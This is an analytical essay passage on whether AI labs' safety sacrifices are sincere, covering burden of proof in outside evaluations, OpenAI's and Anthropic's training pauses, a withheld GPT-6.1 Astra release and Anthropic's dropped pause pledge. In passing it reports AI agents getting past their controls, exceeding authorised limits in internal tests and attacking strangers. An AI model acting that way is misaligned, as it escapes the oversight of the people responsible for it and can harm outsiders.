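Even when the evaluator is fully independent, outside testing may put the burden of proof on the wrong party. Some campaigners object that under the current arrangements a lab may keep building until somebody else shows that a particular model is dangerous, which leaves the public, or a nonprofit acting for it, to supply the proof. For new medicines, American law has since 1962 required the manufacturer to show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it.

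The difference matters because evaluations often give unclear results. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is very hard to make sure test results are informative outside the setting of the test. An unclear result delays a model's release if the developer has to prove safety, but allows it if outsiders have to prove danger. The labs would gain from the second rule whether or not their concern is sincere, because they could keep selling the model while scientists argue over the results.

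Supporters of evaluation answer that a regulator would need trained evaluators and tested methods before it could demand proof, and that voluntary work builds both. The rules for medicines also developed over decades, and the most important step followed a public disaster. This argument defends the evaluators well but is less helpful to the labs, because they could accept the burden of proof today by promising not to train or release a model until an outsider had confirmed specific claims about its safety.

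OpenAI has partly accepted findings it does not control. It makes the four claims about its models, and Apollo checks whether the evidence supports them. But their announced terms don't oblige OpenAI to stop anything if a claim turns out to be false. Apollo's only sanction is a critical report, which may omit some of the evidence.

### Pauses and withheld models

A lab that stops training loses training time, which is a more tangible loss than privacy. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. In this stage, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September, after another agent got past its controls, it paused other training and use of its most capable models with tools. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported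 that OpenAI also dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its riskier training environments (the simulated settings in which models practise) for several weeks. It also delayed pretraining by at least six weeks.

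| Sacrifice | Probable cost | Commercial explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | At most two weeks of a lead of about four months | Another attack could bring lawsuits and lose customers |
| OpenAI's September pause | Larger, because it covered more work | The same, with legislators and prosecutors now paying attention |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | The extra sales a better version would have brought | Businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions |
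| Anthropic's paused environments | Several weeks of one kind of training | The company had to repair faulty tests anyway |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | About a third of a four-month lead if it lasted six weeks, and more if it lasted longer | The company may have lacked chips or needed time for other reasons |

The estimates use the four-month lag that Epoch AI measured for open-weight models and assume that followers kept advancing at their usual speed. The estimates probably overstate how much each lab lost per week, because each lab continued other research and could use the idle chips to serve customers.

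Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. None of the publications METR lists up to 5 November reviews whether a lab paused when it said it did. An embedded evaluator with access to the records of a lab's computers could check this fairly easily. The shelved release is easier to observe because the public can see whether a model is on sale, but only OpenAI knows how much the test results affected its decision. AISI has also tested a GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI did not give up on the series.

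The pauses are only modest evidence of sincere concern, because most of them followed incidents, and a company with no interest in safety might also stop to repair a system that had attacked strangers. A pause before any incident would be stronger evidence, as would one that lasted after the immediate fault had been fixed. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign against OpenAI's move away from nonprofit control, pointed out that OpenAI's staff also had to decide how quickly to resume training after only partial repairs. The campaigners want the nonprofit to answer for those decisions, because OpenAI made safety commitments to state attorneys general when it restructured.

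According to TheZvi, Amodei's own list of Anthropic's sacrifices includes delaying the release of Claude Mythos Preview, aggressively filtering out biological information, refusing to sell to Chinese companies and giving 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. Amodei noted that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each. If the gift is 5% of the whole company, it is worth about $75 billion at the valuation Hot Air reported. That would be far more than the probable cost of any pause, and investors could verify the gift. But it would be better evidence of generosity than of willingness to slow down.

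The best-verified cost on Amodei's list is from the conflict with the Pentagon in February, when Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for "all lawful uses". The government confirmed the cost by banning the company. A purely commercial company would probably have compromised with such a large customer, although Anthropic may have gained some goodwill among its employees and other buyers. The dispute is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes lose money for a principle. It is weaker evidence about why the company wants outside testing, because it concerned how the military could use a model.

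The labs kept releasing models during the delays. OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest training run. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay on pace. Anthropic's release wasn't hypocritical, because METR tested the model first and Amodei had not asked companies to stop releasing models. But the continued releases do limit how much the labs can have lost through the delays. If labs are progressing at double their earlier speed, as METR estimates, a lab that lost six weeks of a year would still make as much progress in the remaining 46 weeks as it used to make in 92.

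### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger safeguards for more capable models. If a model was too risky for the existing safeguards, the company would hold it back until the safeguards improved. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause development if it thought its models were unsafe. Jared Kaplan, the co-founder responsible for the policy, told Transformer that the original had consisted of "unilateral commitments" (*The end of voluntary pauses*). Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

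Anthropic had already loosened the policy once. In 2023 it promised to define the safeguards for its fourth level of risk before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude 4 Opus under third-level protections without fully keeping that promise. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that a spokesperson called the 2023 text "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic later added that it had defined the level of ability that would trigger the fourth level. It had not published the detailed warning tests it had also promised.

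The race between the labs makes the February change compatible with Amodei's later call for coordination, but the change fits less well with the reason for making such a promise. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and the promise was valuable because the company would keep it even when that became difficult. Anthropic withdrew it at about the point when it began to matter. Investors and legislators should expect the same of other voluntary promises that depend on what competitors do, including some in the White House accord.

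METR's November report is an early test of the new policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic had already crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stands. Under the February version, the company has not promised to pause even if it agrees with Cotra.
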